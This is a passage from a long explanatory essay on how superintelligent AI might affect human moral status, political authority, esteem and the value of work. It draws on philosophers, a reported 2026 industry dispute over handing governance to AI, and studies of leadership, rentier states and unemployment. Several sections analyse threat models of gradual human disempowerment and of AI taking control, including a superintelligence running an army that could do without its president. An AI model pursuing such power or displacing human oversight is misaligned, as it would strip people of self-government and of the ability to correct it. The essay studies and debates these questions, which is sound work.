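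Nozick noticed that the rule against sacrificing people might forbid sacrificing them for anyone's benefit, or only for the benefit of other people. To tell the two apart, he imagined visitors from another planet who pass through all our stages of moral development in childhood and then through fourteen more. They say that they may sacrifice us to preserve their higher capacities, but that they can't explain why because we haven't reached the stages at which the reason becomes clear.

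He saw one reason for doubt, which is that later stages needn't be better, since senility also comes after many earlier stages. But he thought that meeting wiser beings who disagreed with us should shake our confidence, and he left the question open.

If moral status depends on exchanging reasons, as Buchanan's account holds, then visitors who claim a right over people owe them a reason, and "you wouldn't understand" isn't one. David Deutsch argues that people can understand anything that has an explanation, in which case the visitors' failure to give one also counts against their claim. If Deutsch is wrong, the visitors might have a reason that people can't understand, and people would have no way to check it. The proof checker Lean can confirm a theorem that nobody understands, but there is no comparable way to confirm that sacrificing somebody is permissible.

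### People with severe cognitive disabilities

Some people will never be able to reason about what they should do or answer for their actions. Most of us believe they have the same moral status as anyone else, but theories of moral status have trouble justifying that belief.

| What gives a being its status | Person with a severe cognitive disability | Typical adult | Conscious superintelligence |
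|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a single line, set at reasoning and accountability | Below the line | Full | Full |
| Passing one or more of several lines | Below the first line | Above the first line | Perhaps above a higher line |
| Degree of mental capacity | Low | Higher | Highest |
| Being human | Full | Full | None from this source |

McMahan accepts much of what the first three rows imply. He thinks we should treat animals considerably better than we do and accept that some severely disabled people have a lower status than we usually say. He adds that their families' ties to them still give everyone else reasons to protect them. The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities, has argued against both him and Singer. She denies that a list of mental abilities could explain why her daughter's life matters. She argues that a person's place in human relationships,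 beginning with being some mother's child, gives that person a claim on everyone.

Kittay's view protects disabled people, but Singer would ask why belonging to the human family should matter morally when belonging to a race does not. A superintelligence could also use the same reasoning to favour its own kind.

Still, anyone sure that Sesha has full moral status has grounds to reject the argument from animals, because its second premise makes status depend on mental capacities. They would then need another explanation of why people rank above mice, or would have to give up that belief too. Someone who keeps the premise and gives disabled people a lower status has much weaker grounds to object when a cleverer being applies the same standard to everyone else.

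### Rule by the wise

The oldest well-known case for giving power to superior minds is in Plato's *Republic*. Plato imagines a ship whose sailors fight over the helm, although none of them has studied navigation, and dismiss the one true navigator as a useless stargazer. Plato thought cities were governed in much the same way, and wanted to give power to philosophers who had trained until the age of fifty. The comparison is strongest when everyone wants to reach the same port, because knowing how to navigate doesn't settle where the passengers should go.

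John Stuart Mill wanted every adult to have a vote and some to have more than one. In 1859 he suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, perhaps three for a foreman, and five or six for a lawyer or a doctor. He later added that the educated must never have enough extra votes to outvote everyone else together. Britain gave some university graduates a second vote until 1948.

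Mill's safeguard wouldn't do much against a superintelligence. Suppose a town has 1,000 human voters and gives a machine 999 votes. The people can still outvote the machine if they all agree, but if even one of them sides with it, it wins by 1,000 votes to 999. Mill was thinking of a class whose members would often disagree.

The philosopher Jason Brennan revived the case in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argues that a defendant could fairly object to a verdict from jurors who ignored the evidence or didn't understand it, because they had used serious power over the defendant incompetently. Voters have serious power too, and many know very little about politics. Brennan therefore defends experiments with "epistocracy", or rule by the knowledgeable. One option is an exam for voters. Another is to record each person's vote and political knowledge, then estimate how the public would have voted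 if it had been well informed. A superintelligence could probably make that estimate much better than a statistician.

A standard result about voting shows how much the case depends on what kind of mistakes people make. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and everyone's errors are independent. To have the best chance of choosing correctly, you should give a voter who is right with probability *p* a weight of

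ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

If votes are weighted by the natural log of the voter's odds of being right, a superintelligence that is right 99.9% of the time gets a weight of about 6.9, and a citizen who is right 51% of the time gets 0.04. The machine's vote therefore counts as much as the votes of about 173 such citizens, which is negligible in a large election. Among a million such citizens, the majority is almost certain to be right with little need for the machine.

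If each citizen is right only 49% of the time, the majority of a large electorate is almost certain to be wrong. Brennan thinks voters make systematic errors about some subjects, such as economics. Real voters also read the same news and copy one another, so a million of them provide far less evidence than a million independent opinions would. A superintelligence might therefore easily outperform the electorate on technical questions, but the electorate has better evidence about whether people's lives are going well.

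### Being right and being boss

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepts that some political answers are better than others and that some people are better at finding them, but he denies that this gives those people a right to rule. His reply to them is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A neighbour who is a doctor may know that you should stop smoking, but she has no right to lock up your cigarettes.

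Estlund thinks political power needs a justification that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Reasonable people can always dispute a claim about who is wise. The educated might share an unnoticed bias that does more harm than their knowledge does good. A superintelligence's lead in mathematics might be beyond dispute, but its judgment about what matters would be much harder to test, and its makers could have unknowingly given it a bias.

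Brennan answers that he claims only that incompetent people have no right to rule others, not that the wise have a right to rule. Estlund's question applies to voters as well, he says, since they also hold power over other people. That seems a fair reply, but it would support rule by a superintelligence only if people as a whole were incompetent to govern themselves, and the arrival of a better candidate doesn't make them any less competent.

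Joseph Raz's account of authority is more favourable to a superior mind. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argued that someone normally has authority over you if following their instructions would help you act on your own reasons better than working out what to do yourself. A superintelligence that understood your reasons and cared about them might meet this test in almost every part of life. But Raz made an exception for matters in which it is more important to decide for yourself than to decide well. Choosing whom to marry is an obvious case. Much of the disagreement between Raz's readers and Estlund's is about whether a people's choice of its laws is another.

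### Moving the competence line

People already restrict one another's choices on grounds of intellect. Courts can stop someone with a serious intellectual disability from signing a contract or refusing treatment. The philosopher Daniel Wikler asked in 1979 what justifies this, and returned to the question thirty years later when considering human enhancement.

If we may overrule people simply because we are more intelligent, then anyone more intelligent than us may overrule us. To avoid this conclusion, most people say that competence is a threshold. Ordinary adults meet it because they can manage everyday life, and intelligence beyond that gives nobody extra rights.

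Wikler replied that society decides how difficult everyday life is. We design our contracts, tax forms and medical choices for people of about average ability. If most people were enhanced, they might redesign them to suit themselves, and a mortgage could become as hard for us to understand as today's mortgages are for someone with a mild intellectual disability. We would have lost none of our abilities, but they would no longer be enough for everyday life. The enhanced could then restrict our choices for our own protection, on the same principle we use today.

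Far more intelligent minds could adopt arrangements too complicated for us without being malicious. Those arrangements might make them much better off, and they would give up some of that benefit by keeping everything simple enough for us. We make the same choice now when we allow financial products that many people can't use safely.

The law in England and Wales contains a partial answer. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person can make a decision if they can understand the relevant information, remember it long enough, weigh it and communicate a choice. An unwise choice doesn't by itself show that they lack this capacity. The Act also says that understanding a simple explanation is enough. A superintelligence ought to be very good at giving simple explanations, so it could help people meet this standard as well as cause them to fall short of it.

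The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, goes further. It recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires governments to give them the support they need to use it. People who wanted to keep their rights among superior minds would have good reason to defend that principle now. But the principle depends on the more capable party paying for the support ("How esteem and power depend on intellect in practice").

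### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever hand their decisions to superintelligent AI. Critics had begun to call the idea "handoverism". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports often hearing it during three weeks in San Francisco, sometimes from people building the technology. One of them disliked the prospect but couldn't see any other outcome. Teslo also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity", provided people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks what part the consent of most of humanity would play, which is close to Estlund's question.

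In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, urged his audience to reject what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that AI would take control of governments and companies. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people shared this view because they thought the outcome "inevitable", not because they thought it good.

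OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took the same side. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), he said that if curing cancer meant people had to "lose all agency and control and voice in the future", that was "a terrible sales pitch". On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". In the same post, quoted in Giella's *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (2026), Wang found it hard to imagine people staying in control of a mind "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". But he called it lazy to treat such a future as inevitable, and wanted companies to build technology that gave everyone more agency.

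Three days later, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that these remarks were aimed at Anthropic. Her sources said that some of its employees believed humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. By her account, these employees reason that once AI is demonstrably better than anyone at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational and perhaps unethical, just as it would make little sense to keep driving once self-driving cars were safer.

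Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said that where lives or safety were at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought it made sense to reward in people, perhaps using standards derived from human values. But he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions, which is the exception Raz made. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

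Amodei replied the same day. He denied wanting people to "surrender human free will" and wrote that "it's absurd to suggest that I do". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei compared rule by AI to autocracy. He thought self-determination wasn't worth giving up even if a central authority made decisions more efficiently. He wanted AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

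Amodei distinguished governing from completing a task. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views about letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). He thought more autonomy on such tasks would often save lives, according to Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). He also accused some rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans.

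The three executives therefore agreed on governing, at least in public. Castro notes that Altman had also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times pointed out that Amodei's post didn't address his earlier remarks. Two writers who looked at his record disagreed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thought the Axios article was uncharitable and found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it was reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supported handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic had been much more explicit.

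Amodei's distinction works well for the self-driving car, because the passenger still chooses the destination and can get out. It works less well for distributing an economy's resources, which could count as a task but is also a large part of what governments do. A more useful test might be whether people can take the power back. The British government has let the Bank of England set interest rates since 1997, but Parliament could end the arrangement with a new law. A handover to a superintelligence might also start out reversible, then become irreversible once nobody else could do the work.

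Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, applies the demand for democratic legitimacy to the earlier decision to build machines that could replace people. All the companies are racing to do this, and nobody voted for it. Amodei's own standard seems to raise the question, as do Altman's and Wang's appeals to human agency. Mowshowitz doubts that any of the companies has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of minds much more capable than their own. The only alternative to a handover he knows of that he doesn't consider at least as bad is not building superintelligent AI.

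## How esteem and power depend on intellect in practice

A superintelligence might rule without any right to, and people might admire or ignore it regardless of what it deserved. The only direct evidence about how intellect leads to influence comes from differences in intellect among people, and groups of people often don't follow their cleverest member.

### Leaders who are too clever

In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton published a mathematical model of influence in groups, which starts by assuming that people follow whoever solves problems better than they do. On that assumption alone, influence keeps rising with intelligence, but more and more slowly, because each extra point puts the leader ahead of fewer new people. Simonton then added that followers have to understand the leader, which the model assumes they can do only if they score at most one standard deviation lower (16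 IQ points on his scale). The model also treats anyone more intelligent than the leader as a potential critic.

Let *x* be the leader's distance above the group's average, in standard deviations, and Φ(*x*) the fraction of a bell curve that lies below *x*. Influence is the share of the group who can follow the leader minus the share who are cleverer:

influence = [Φ(x) − Φ(x − 1)] − [1 − Φ(x)]

This is greatest when *x* = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2, which means an IQ of 119 in a group that averages 100.

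| Leader's IQ | Can follow the leader | Are cleverer than the leader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 50% | −16 |
| 108 | 38% | 31% | +7 |
| 119 | 31% | 12% | +19 |
| 132 | 14% | 2% | +11 |
| 148 | 2% | 0.1% | +2 |

The 16-point limit is only an assumption, but the peak doesn't depend on it much. If people could follow someone 32 points above them, the best IQ for a leader would be about 122. The peak depends far more on the group's average IQ. In a group that averages 110, the best IQ for a leader would be about 129.

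Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) tested the model in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*. They collected ratings of 379 middle managers in 30 countries from 2,905 of their subordinates, colleagues and bosses. Some of the managers also took a 12-minute intelligence test, and 171 had complete data. The researchers guessed that subordinates had an average IQ of about 106 and predicted that ratings would peak for managers with an IQ of about 124. Ratings peaked at about 120, and the difference could be due to chance.

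The evidence that ratings fall beyond the peak is weaker than the evidence that they rise before it. The managers' IQs averaged 111 and roughly followed a bell curve, so only about 40 of the 171 would have scored above 120, and about ten above 130. The researchers also fitted a parabola to the data, and the behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn showed in 2018 that a fitted parabola can turn downwards even when the true relationship levels off.

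The ratings also measured how managers came across, not what they achieved. Among American presidents, intelligence seems to relate differently to each. Historians' ratings of presidents have a correlation of 0.55 with estimates of their intelligence, but the brightest presidents won election by the narrowest margins.

### The supposed 30-point limit

A more extreme claim circulates online, that two people can't really communicate if their IQs differ by more than 30 points. People usually credit it to Leta Hollingworth, a psychologist who studied very bright children in New York in the 1920s and 1930s. Neuroskeptic (2017), a pseudonymous blogger, traced its history in *The Myth of The 30 IQ Point "Communication Range"*. Hollingworth had written only about leadership among children, which she thought tended to break down when the gap exceeded about 30 points. In 1987 Grady Towers, a member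 of several high-IQ societies, took this to imply a limit on all "genuine communication". Neither offered data for the figure.

Hollingworth also thought that children with IQs above 160 had little chance of becoming popular leaders in an ordinary school, according to the Davidson Institute's *Extreme Precocity*. But she described an exception, an eleven-year-old with an IQ of nearly 180 who ran for class president against sixteen-year-olds. When a rival's supporter objected to having a president in knee pants, the boy pointed to a portrait of George Washington, who had worn them too. He won by a large majority.

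The claim that a 30-point IQ gap prevents proper conversation is more plausible for children than for adults. When the claim was made, IQ was based on mental age, so a 30-point gap between two ten-year-olds meant a three-year difference in development, whereas two adults with the same gap are both grown up. If the limit applied to adults, about one in six pairs of strangers and one in twenty pairs of siblings would be unable to converse properly.

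### Why machines need not follow the same curve

It would be a mistake to extend the table to a superintelligence and conclude that it would have no influence because nobody could follow it. The leaders in Simonton's model don't simplify what they say, and simplifying might seem condescending to some followers and unsophisticated to others. A machine, however, can talk to each person separately, so it can explain a tax proposal one way to an accountant and another way to a teenager. Antonakis and colleagues accept that if a leader's message were simple enough for everyone and everyone accepted it, comprehension would stop mattering. Influence would then never fall as intelligence rose.

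People like a leader to resemble the group, and a machine would resemble it less than any clever human does. But a moderately clever politician could win votes by repeating a superintelligence's advice in their own words, which would give the machine much of the influence.

### Prestige, dominance and being outdone

In *The evolution of prestige*, the anthropologists Henrich and Gil-White (2001) distinguish two ways people get rank. Dominance comes from force or the threat of it, as with a school bully, while prestige comes from esteem, as when apprentices willingly defer to a master carpenter.

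Henrich and Gil-White explain prestige as deference given in exchange for the chance to learn. Humans depend on learning from one another, so natural selection favoured people who could pick out the most successful and copy them. Learners flatter skilled people and do them favours in return for their company, because copying works best up close and over a long time.

If that is right, learners have no reason to seek the favor of a machine that teaches anyone with a subscription. They might take its advice all day without looking up to it, as drivers do with satellite navigation. Human experts would have more to lose, because an apprentice who can ask a machine no longer has to please the carpenter. Experts might keep some prestige for other things, such as getting members of a group to cooperate, which Cheng notes in *Dominance, prestige, and leveling* is another way prestigious people can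 benefit a group.

But evolved habits can outlast the reason for them. Football fans admire players they will never meet, let alone learn from. A superintelligence could also keep its best ideas to itself and make people compete for access, and then it would receive the same flattery as a human master.

Dominance depends on the ability to do harm, and intellect is only one way of getting that ability. A superintelligence in control of a country's power stations could threaten everyone there, but one that couldn't affect anything outside its own computer, even by persuading people, would be no threat.

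The psychologist Abraham Tesser found that being outperformed hurts most when the other person is close to you and the field is one you care about. If you don't care about the field, you can enjoy a friend's success and boast about knowing them. In a 1980 experiment by Tesser and Jonathan Smith, men gave clues in a word game to a friend and to strangers. They gave the friend easier clues when they thought it was only a game, but tended to give the friend harder ones when they thought it tested important abilities.

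On Tesser's account, losing to a machine should hurt less than losing to your sister, because a machine is about as distant as a rival can be. A colleague who overtakes you by using a better AI system might hurt you more than the system does. If your enhanced granddaughter became a physicist, you would be proud of her if you were a cook, but you might find her success painful if you were a physicist too. But Tesser's participants were only outperformed by another person, whereas mathematicians have faced something closer to losing the purpose of their work (see "How people have reacted to being surpassed").

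### The fame of chess champions

Chess has been a test of these predictions since Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Human champions are still famous. Magnus Carlsen modelled for a fashion label in 2010, and Norwegian television showed his 2013 title match live. The website Chess.com passed 100 million members in December 2022, after a pandemic and a popular television drama about a chess prodigy. Public tournaments between engines have a small following, although the chess is better.

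The prize fund for the world championship match fell from $3 million in 1990, about $7 million in 2024 prices, to $2.5 million in 2024. The decline may have little to do with engines, since the 1990 match was between Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov, whose rivalry had become part of Soviet politics. Still, it is a reason not to say that chess has simply flourished.

The simplest version of the prestige theory poorly explains why millions admire Carlsen when anyone can learn from Stockfish for free. Tesser's account explains it better, since most fans never hoped to be world champion and lose nothing by admiring one. Fans also seem to care about the contest between people. When Carlsen withdrew from a tournament in 2022 after losing to Hans Niemann, and later accused him of cheating, the dispute made news around the world. If spectators only wanted good moves, they wouldn't have minded where the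 moves came from.

Grandmasters did lose their standing as the final authority on chess moves. A beginner watching online can now see an engine's evaluation of every move and notice a champion's blunder before the champion does. People still admire Magnus Carlsen, but they trust the engine Stockfish more when the two disagree about a move. Doctors and lawyers could lose their authority in the same way, and they might lose admiration too, since a patient who trusts a machine's diagnosis may have no reason to watch the doctor at work.

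### Whether machines would level rank among people

If a superintelligence outclassed everyone, the difference between a brilliant person and an ordinary one might stop mattering much. Michael Young's satire *The Rise of the Meritocracy* (1958) shows why some people would welcome this change. Its narrator, a complacent sociologist writing in 2034, describes a Britain that ranks everyone by intelligence and effort. The lower classes can no longer tell themselves that they never had a chance, so they have only themselves to blame, and the clever feel they deserve everything they have. The narrator expects no serious trouble, but a footnote reveals that rebels killed him before his work was published.

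A superintelligence would undermine that ranking, because hardly anyone would need clever people either. Failing an exam would then be weaker evidence that someone was less useful than the people who passed. Young's book also contains a manifesto proposing that people value one another for qualities such as kindness, courage and imagination as well as intelligence. That proposal would be easier to defend once intelligence no longer earned anyone a living.

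Whether the useful differences shrink depends on how machines help. Suppose one lawyer can handle four cases a month and another eight. If an AI system handles 92 more for each, they finish 96 and 100, and the better lawyer's lead falls from 100% to about 4%. If the system instead makes each of them twelve times as productive, they finish 48 and 96, and the lead stays at 100%. Studies of existing AI have found both patterns. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant helped inexperienced customer-service workers a good deal but barely helped the most skilled. Nicholas Otis and colleagues found that AI advice helped entrepreneurs in Kenya who were already doing well and harmed those who were struggling.

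In the first case, talent matters less and machines matter more. If the weaker lawyer can afford two systems, that lawyer finishes 188 cases while the better one finishes 100. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of online essays, predicts the same shift throughout society, with power coming from land, capital and control of AI. A poor but gifted child could once hope to rise by being useful to somebody. If machines did all the useful work, such a child might have no comparable way to rise, and Young's meritocracy would give way to something closer to an aristocracy.

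Esteem probably wouldn't become equal either. In a large online experiment presented at a Cultural Evolution Society conference (2024), people's choices of whom to learn from produced very unequal groups. A few people had most of the influence, and they were usually, but not always, skilled. People who no longer competed over intelligence could still compete over sport, looks, generosity and wealth.

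### Rulers who no longer need the people

Power has never gone mainly to the cleverest, and most rulers govern many people more intelligent than they are. They do need those people, though. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that this need is a large part of why governments treat citizens well. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and add that human control could fade without any AI system rebelling. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

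1. Companies replace workers with AI, so governments collect less tax from wages and more from the profits AI makes.
2. Spending on people stops paying for itself, because healthy and educated citizens no longer bring in much revenue.
3. Governments replace soldiers and police with machines. Rulers now have to avoid angering the population their forces come from, and a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd. A drone that worked as intended would not refuse.
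4. AI also takes over the work of officials, who can currently question an order or use their discretion in applying a rule.
5. Ignoring people becomes cheap. Elections may continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what they mean, and a strike or a protest no longer stops anything important.

Schooling is an example of the second step. Suppose a government spends $100,000 on educating a child, who later pays an extra $150,000 in tax as a result. The government gains $50,000, even if it cares nothing for the child. If AI does most of the work and the extra tax falls to $10,000, the government loses $90,000. Parents would want schools just as much, but a ruler who cared only about revenue would close them.

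Competition makes each step toward replacing people with AI harder to refuse. A country that kept people in its army and offices might fall behind one that didn't. Companies that profit from AI could also spend some of their profits on changing policy and public opinion.

Some history supports the idea that rulers share power with people they need. Britain gave most women over 30 the vote in 1918, after they had done much of the work of the First World War, and the United States lowered its voting age to 18 during the Vietnam War. *The Intelligence Curse* gives a much older example. Bronze was scarce, so the small elite who could fight with bronze weapons dominated. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men, and power spread more widely. AI would be like bronze if only a few companies and governments could afford the best systems, and more like iron if anyone could run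 a system nearly as good.

The pattern has exceptions. Women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 without a war, and pensioners in rich democracies benefit greatly from governments that no longer need their work. But pensioners have the support of workers who expect to grow old themselves. If nobody worked, there would be no majority whose work was needed and who shared the interests of everyone else.

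### What oil states show

Rulers who live on oil or minerals already have an income that doesn't depend much on their citizens' work. Political scientists call their countries rentier states, and have argued for decades about whether such wealth is a curse. Michael Ross, in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), finds robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments last longer. Haber and Menaldo (2011) had disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, using records going back to 1800. Andersen and Ross replied that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies. If they are right, the effect depends on who receives the money, so a government that merely had AI companies on its territory might not become independent of its people.

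Governments with plenty of resource revenue treat their people very differently from one another. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining. Norway is a rich democracy with a public fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen, while nearly three-quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. The share of revenue from resources can't explain that difference.

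Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil, and it remained one afterwards. *The Intelligence Curse* cites research suggesting that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is good news for today's democracies, but Norway still needed its people to staff the oil rigs, the tax office and the army. No country has yet tried to stay democratic without needing its people.

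Dictatorships also differ in how well they look after their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, about $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single ruler from the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which calls for governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after people, is therefore wrong to list Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

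The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog explain the contrast by the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan had reason to fear an uprising and spent money to prevent one. *The Intelligence Curse* doubts that this threat would protect people from a ruler with advanced AI, because surveillance could detect a revolt early and drones could crush it. The oil states are therefore evidence for both sides. They show that rulers can treat people well without needing their taxes, but Oman's rulers seem to have done so because the people could still revolt.

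### Whether people would stop it

People could fight back long before they became powerless. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' contain plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that slows the decline, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. But people react to what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail rush to withdraw their savings. Fear of being replaced could likewise lead to strikes, new political parties and restrictive laws well before machines could do everyone's job.

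That seems right about the early stages, when a general strike would still hurt, but the same strike would accomplish nothing once machines did the work. Kulveit and colleagues also think people may not notice in time that they are losing influence, because life could be improving, with crime falling and incomes rising. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) offers some support for this. Its estimates for twelve industrialised countries imply that technology which reduced workers' share of income would raise their wages. Workers might therefore have little to complain about until they had lost most of their bargaining power.

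Another hope is that looking after people would become so cheap that no ruler would refuse to do it. Giving eight billion people $30,000 a year each would cost $240 trillion, about twice the world's present output. If AI made the economy a hundred times larger and prices didn't rise, the same payments would cost about 2% of output. A ruler would need only a little kindness to pay that. But people would also depend on the kindness of every later ruler, and they couldn't force any of them to keep paying.

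Rulers might not be safe either. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI would make authoritarian states less secure, because AI agents can break the law or undermine the regime and don't feel loyalty or honour. Such a state would also have many more redundant and resentful citizens. This gives a dictator a reason to hesitate before relying on AI, though a dictator's fall need not return power to the people. A president could replace soldiers with an army of machines, but a superintelligence running that army might be able to do without the president.

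## Whether it is bad not to be needed

Restrepo ends his account of an economy that runs on compute by saying that work used to give people "the sense that they would be missed". If half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but the one he describes would carry on. Whether that would be bad for people depends on what he means by "missed".

You are useful to someone if what you do makes them better off. They need you if they would be worse off without you even with the best available substitute. You matter to them if they notice you, value you and would miss you for your own sake. A newborn baby isn't useful to anyone but matters a great deal to its parents. A supermarket cashier is useful to hundreds of customers a day, but the shop can find another cashier within a week. The captain of a galley needed his enslaved rowers, but they didn't matter to him.

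If all work were automated, employers would no longer miss an absent worker's output. This need not change how much a family misses an absent relative, because they miss the person rather than the work.

### What is new when everyone is replaceable

Most workers are already replaceable. If a nurse in Leeds resigns, the hospital hires another and the patients hardly notice. But the new nurse may have left a job in York, leaving a gap there, and the chain ends only when some hospital goes short or somebody gives up other work to fill the gap. The country loses about one person's work, which in a competitive market is worth about one person's wage. One person leaving work in Restrepo's economy would also cost it about one wage, because the compute needed to replace a worker costs as much as the wage.

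The difference appears when many people leave at once. If labour earned 60% of all income, halving the workforce would cut output by about a third in a textbook model (1 − 0.5^0.6). The real loss would probably be far greater, because a power station can't run on half its staff. If labour earned 1% of income, as it eventually would in the economy Restrepo models, halving the workforce would cut output by 0.5%.

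Full automation would remove two consolations now open to people who are easy to replace. The first is pride in belonging to a group that nobody could do without. Many people vote because voters together decide every election, even though a single vote almost never does. The second is the chance to find other work that somebody needs done, as a typist could after losing her job to the word processor.

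Not being needed isn't obviously bad, because a person can be needed only when someone else is in need. A doctor who hoped a disease would survive so that she could keep treating it would have her priorities wrong. But if she felt lost once a cure arrived, that would still be bad for her, and evidence about people without jobs gives some idea of how bad it might be.

### An unemployed town

Marienthal was a factory village about twenty miles from Vienna. Its textile mill closed in 1929, and two years later only one family in five had a member with regular work. A team from Vienna went to study the rest and, according to Migrant Knowledge (2020), gathered records on 478 families, life histories of 62 people and time sheets from 80.

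The villagers had far more free time than before and did less with it. *Marienthal* (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, first published in 1933) reports that loans from the workers' library fell by 49% in two years, although the library had stopped charging for them. Subscriptions to the main socialist newspaper fell by 60%, despite a reduced price for the unemployed. One man could account for an hour of his morning only by writing "in the meantime midday comes around".

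The researchers also hid behind a window and watched people walk down the main street. Of 68 men, 46 stopped at least twice, but only 5 of 32 women did. The women still had homes to run and families who needed them, and Jahoda and colleagues call them "merely unpaid, not really unemployed". Yet many wanted to go back to the mill, and one said it was "not only for the money", because a person stuck between four walls "isn't really alive". So being needed at home did not make up for everything the factory had given them.

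We can't tell from Marienthal how much of the damage came from losing work, because the villagers had also become very poor. Relief payments were about a quarter of normal wages, and some people ate cats and dogs. The families who coped best, whom the researchers called "unbroken", also had the most money, at about 34 schillings a month per adult or equivalent. Those in despair or apathy had between 19 and 25.

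### What work supplies besides pay

Marie Jahoda later theorized from what she had seen that people take jobs for the pay but also get five things they may not have been looking for: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a share in a collective purpose, status, and a reason to be active. Collective purpose includes the sense of being useful to others. *Heterogeneities in the latent functions of employment* quotes her as writing that without these things, unemployed people "become disheartened, lose their self-respect and their sense of time".

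Unemployed people suffer more distress than people with jobs. In 2009 Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser combined 237 studies comparing the two groups and found psychological problems in 34% of the unemployed and 16% of the employed. Depressed people may be more likely to lose their jobs, but that can't explain what happens when a whole plant closes. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes a Danish study of plant closures in which workers' death rate was 79% higher in the year they lost their jobs and still 11% higher twenty years later.

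Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023), in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*, tested Jahoda's theory on 106 studies. The table shows how far employed people score above two other groups on average, in standard deviations. The last column shows how much better a person's mental health tends to be, in the same units, when they score one standard deviation higher on one item and the same on the others.

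| What a job supplies | Lead over unemployed people | Lead over retired people | Link with mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough money | 0.73 | No clear lead | 0.20 |
| Collective purpose | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | No clear lead | 0.15 |
| Status | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Money has the strongest link with mental health, followed by collective purpose. The six factors together account for only 19% of the differences in mental health between people. Mental health probably also influences some of the factors, since depression can make any activity seem pointless.

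A job can supply these things even to someone who is easy to replace. In *The need for work*, a survey of 998 Germans, unskilled manual workers reported more of these things than people without jobs did. So it seems people can feel useful even if no one needs them in particular.

### Paid work against the same money

Separating the effects of work from those of pay requires giving people the same money with and without a job. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) did this in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, where the law bars refugees from formal jobs. They randomly assigned 149 camp blocks, with five participants in each, to three groups for eight weeks.

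| Group | Blocks | Weekly payment | What people did | Gain in well-being over the control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 33 | 50 taka ($0.60) | A five-minute survey each week | |
| Cash | 33 | 450 taka ($5.30) | The same survey | 0.06, which could be chance |
| Work | 83 | About 450 taka | The survey and about three days' work | 0.21 |

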